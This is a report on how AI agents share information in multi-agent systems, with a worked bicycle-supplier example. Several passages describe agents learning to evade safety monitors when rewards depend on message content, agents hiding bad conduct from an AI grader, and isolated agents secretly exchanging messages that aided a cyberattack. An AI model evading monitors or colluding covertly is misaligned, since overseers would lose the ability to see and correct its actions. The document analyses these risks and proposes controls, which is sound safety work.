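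Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report commissioned by the Australian government, advise developers not to base training rewards on the content of agents' messages or the scores of safety monitors, because agents may otherwise learn to evade oversight. CoSIR goes against this advice by rewarding message content. A reasonable compromise would be to reward messages only in artificial tasks with checkable facts, and never to train on the messages and monitor scores that people rely on to supervise agents at work. The team reward used by Jha and colleagues doesn't depend on the messages' content, but it favours teams that write less. Anderson points out that such pressure may make messages harder for people to interpret.

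### Why training may matter more than prompts

Telling agents to share could avoid these difficulties, and explicit instructions did help the teams in the company task. But Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will rely less on hand-written rules for coordination. Users once had to tell models to think step by step, until training made the instruction unnecessary. Epoch AI expects the same to happen to prompts that fix how many agents to start and what each should do, because agents in the middle of a task will have more information about what it requires than a designer had when writing the rules.

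In the number task, agents with individual rewards learned not to send their numbers, even though the prompt explained the task and included an example of a broadcast. If companies increasingly train agents together, the rewards they use may determine how much the agents share, regardless of the prompt. Epoch AI's forecast mainly concerns agents from one provider and is much less certain for agents with competing interests.

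### Letting agents ask

An agent that is willing to share may not know what its partner lacks. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether letting the partner ask helps. Two agents on opposite sides of a table must sort objects into four bins. Each agent can reach only two bins and has only some of the clues (for example, that two objects belong in the same bin). The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1-8B that could volunteer clues, ask for them, or do both.

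They also added a verifier, a program that checks an agent's proposed actions before the agent acts. The agent proposes four actions, and the verifier picks the first that is physically possible, doesn't repeat something already said, and is consistent with everything that follows from the agent's clues. The table shows how often pairs finished the game.

| What the agents can do | Without verifier | With verifier |
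|---|---|---|
| Volunteer clues and ask for them | 59% | 89% |
| Ask, and answer when asked | 57% | 83% |
| Volunteer clues only | 37% | 65% |

When agents could only volunteer clues, 79 percent of the clues they gave were redundant, compared with fewer than 1 percent when they could share only in reply to a question. An agent that has been asked a question knows what its partner is missing and doesn't have to guess.

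The partners need compatible abilities, however. When an agent that could only volunteer clues played with one that could only ask and answer, the pair succeeded just 41 percent of the time, even with the verifier. The first agent couldn't ask questions, so the second had no chance to tell it anything.

Agents that couldn't communicate at all sometimes did better than any of these pairs. One version, trained without written reasoning, succeeded 85 percent of the time without the verifier and 94 percent with it. It kept trying placements until they worked. In games with human partners, the silent agent made 3.6 rejected placements per game, compared with 1.9 for the agent that could both volunteer and ask. Trial and error can replace communication here because a mistake wastes only one move, but it would be a poor strategy for an agent that places real orders.

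### Choosing the form of a message

Questions help only if an agent notices that information is missing. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a form instead of writing free text. In their example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but doesn't mention where the traveller is. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the box for the departure airport would be empty, so the booking agent would stop and ask.

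A form shows an omission as a blank, but only for facts its designer anticipated. In the hidden-profile task about the three destinations, an evacuation form might have a box for the condition of the bridge, but probably not for a water release at an upstream dam. Forms also don't ensure that both sides mean the same thing. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March and a supplier who reads the same entries as 18 crates for 3 July.

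Sending everything can also fail. In the maze task studied by Shi and colleagues, where each agent had half the map, two models almost never succeeded when each agent received its partner's entire previous response. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, solved more than 85 percent of the mazes with the full map.

Sending probabilities for each move takes far less space, but the receiver must be able to trust them. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, moves rated at 70 percent turn out to be right 70 percent of the time. In the earlier coin-toss example, if the first toss is heads, Alice says that "yes" has a probability of 0.70, and a calibrated Bob replies 0.55 if the second toss was tails or 0.85 if it was heads. Now suppose Bob is underconfident, so that his probabilities are only half as far from 0.50 as they should be, and he then adds 0.20 because Alice's probability was that far above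 0.50. He says 0.725 for tails and 0.875 for heads. If Alice rounds to the nearest value she expects, she takes both replies to mean 0.85 and concludes that the second toss was heads even when it was tails.

Bob's two replies still differ, so anyone who has seen enough past exchanges can learn that 0.725 means tails. Shi and colleagues trained a small neural network to make corrections like this, using 100 mazes for which they knew the right moves. On 30 other mazes, the corrected probabilities at least doubled the success rate of each of the four models they tested.

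Some of this gain did not come from better communication. The exit was always at the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, the trained correction worked about as well as a crude rule that replaced any recommendation to go up or left with down or right, chosen at random with equal probability. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule, so it apparently recovered some information from the messages themselves.

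### When the agents have different owners

Two companies won't usually pool their profits, so their agents need another reason to share. *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents* (Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed, 2014) studies agents that meet in random pairs while all trying to estimate the same quantity. Suppose sending an estimate lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and receiving one raises it by 3. Each agent does better by 1 if it refuses to send, whatever its partner does, so both refuse and miss the net gain of 2 that each would get if both shared.

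Yu and colleagues added a reputation score that summarises an agent's past behaviour and helps its partner predict whether it will reciprocate. An agent that refuses to share still avoids a loss of 1 today, but it may lose 3 at a later meeting. In their analysis, this restores sharing. When sending an estimate carries a large loss, the scheme also does better than a rule of always sharing, because agents can stop once their estimates are so accurate that the gain from another one is smaller than the loss from sending it. They tested the scheme in simulations of simple statistical agents, not language models.

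A reputation works only if the agent can't discard it. Reid and colleagues note that an agent with a bad record could return under a new name unless its identity is permanent. A reputation score may also show that an agent shared information but not what it withheld.

Evidence can help when a truthful agent has no way to make itself believed. Reid and colleagues suggest letting agents prove a claim without revealing the details behind it. A buyer could, for example, prove that it has enough money for a purchase without showing its bank balance. As disclosure theory predicts, a seller then has reason to suspect a buyer that offers no proof, but only if the seller knows that honest buyers can easily get proof.

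### When a rival informant helps

A receiver may also learn from one sender what another leaves out. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders*, Gundogan and Bastopcu (2026) worked out when this happens in a model where every report is true but the senders choose how often to report.

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a seller has a part in stock. New stock takes a week to arrive on average and sells out after a third of a week, so the part is available a quarter of the time. A buyer who always assumes it is sold out is right 75 percent of the time. The seller wants the buyer to think the part is available, so it announces new stock quickly and is slow to report that it has sold out. The buyer either believes the latest report or ignores all reports, whichever makes it right more often. A seller on its own therefore reports shortages just often enough to keep the buyer listening, and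 the buyer gains nothing from the reports.

Now add a rival that wants the buyer to think the part is sold out. The seller has one reporting rate for when the part is in stock and another for when it isn't, and the two can add up to at most 6 a week. Gundogan and Bastopcu's formulas then give these results:

| Rival's rate of reporting while the part is sold out | Time the buyer thinks the part is available | Time the buyer is right |
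|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 75% |
| 2 a week | 37.5% | 75% |
| 6 a week | 25% | 85% |

When the rival sends 2 reports of shortages a week, they only replace reports the seller would have made. The seller no longer has to admit to shortages to keep the buyer listening, so it uses all its capacity to report good news. The rival ends up worse off than if it had reported nothing, and the buyer is no better off. When the rival sends 6 a week, the buyer gets more reports of shortages than the seller needed to supply, and both the rival and the buyer gain.

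The rival's best choice is therefore either to stay silent or to send as many reports as it can. In this example, it should report only if it can send more than about 2.7 reports a week. If the seller's own capacity is small enough, the rival should stay silent no matter how many reports it can send. Adding an opposing informant therefore helps the receiver only if that informant has enough capacity and a reason to use it. The model also assumes that the buyer draws no conclusion from silence. A more sceptical buyer might take a long gap since the last report of new stock as a sign that the part has sold out.

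### Deciding who may tell what to whom

Designers don't always want agents to share more. According to Anderson, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages in July 2026 that helped them carry out a cyberattack they might not have managed separately.

Anderson argues that developers must guard against secret cooperation without making agents unable to cooperate or too quick to fight, but offers no detailed rules for information flows. Testing agents one at a time isn't enough, because a group can do things that none of its members would do alone. Anderson also recommends monitoring a group with models different from those in it, preferably from another family, so that the monitors and agents don't all fail in the same way. Adding a language model to grade the agents' conduct won't solve the problem if bad conduct still earns a high reward, since agents may learn to hide it from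 the grader.

Reid and colleagues make more specific suggestions, which they present as technical controls rather than policy recommendations. Each agent should receive only the information it is allowed to pass on, and an agent that serves several clients should handle each one separately. An agent can also use placeholders for sensitive values, and a trusted program fills in the values after checking who will receive them. Agents should communicate only through monitored channels.

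These controls are safer than telling an agent to keep a secret, because an agent can't leak information it never received. But it also can't recognise when a missing fact matters, and hiding information had mixed effects on the teams Yadav and colleagues tested. A designer therefore has to decide whether to restrict information on each link between agents.

### A firm and its supplier

Suppose a bicycle maker needs 500 frames. Its planning agent has the factory's schedule, its finance agent has the firm's limit of $90 a frame, and its buying agent deals with the supplier's agent. The supplier offers the frames at $84 each for delivery on 1 March or $80 each for delivery on 15 March.

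| Link | What should flow | What should not | Main lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and finance | What a delay would cost | Nothing relevant | Shared reward, figures instead of recommendations |
| Planning to buying | Quantity, specifications, preferred date | Reasons the firm could wait | Form with required boxes |
| Finance to buying | Approval of a particular offer | The $90 limit | Minimum data |
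| Buying to supplier | Quantity, specifications, date | The firm's costs and limits | Form, monitored channel |
| Supplier to buying | Price, delivery date, known risks to it | The supplier's costs | Evidence, reputation, penalty |
| Supplier to planning or finance | Nothing | Everything | No channel |

Waiting until 15 March would save $2,000, but it would also leave an assembly line idle, at a cost of $1,500, and the firm would owe a customer $1,000 for late bicycles. The planning agent has data on only the first cost, and the finance agent on only the second. Each cost is smaller than the saving, so if the agents exchanged only recommendations, both would recommend waiting. Together the costs come to $2,500, so the earlier date is better. The agents therefore need to send each other the amounts. Since they work for the same firm, its developers can train them on a shared reward, which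 removes any reason to hold the figures back.

The buying agent doesn't need to know the $90 limit. It can ask the finance agent to approve an offer, but it should ask only when it is ready to accept. If it told the supplier whether each price it suggested was approved, a supplier that knew the limit was a whole number of dollars from $80 to $95 could find it with four questions, each halving the range.

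The supplier's agent may know something the firm needs to know, such as that a broken machine makes a delay likely. The two agents can't share a reward, but the buying agent can ask directly about known risks, so that the supplier's agent would have to answer falsely to hide the problem. It can also ask for proof that a production slot has been reserved. The firm can keep a record of promised and actual delivery dates under the supplier's permanent identity.

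A penalty for late delivery gives the supplier a reason to reveal the risk through the date it chooses. Suppose the penalty is $4,000, both dates cost the supplier the same to meet, and promising 1 March brings in $2,000 more than promising 15 March. If the supplier had a 60 percent chance of missing 1 March, it would expect to lose $2,400 in penalties, so it would do better to offer only 15 March. If the chance were 10 percent, it would expect to lose only $400 and would still gain by promising 1 March. The penalty must be binding, because a promise to pay that can't be enforced would also be cheap talk.

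The firm can test the design by changing one fact at a time in a simulation. If the idle assembly line costs $500 instead of $1,500, the total cost of waiting falls to $1,500, and the buying agent should switch to the later date, changing only the requested date in its messages to the supplier. If the date doesn't change, the planning agent's figure isn't affecting the decision. If the messages mention the assembly line, the buying agent is passing the planning agent's information to the supplier.
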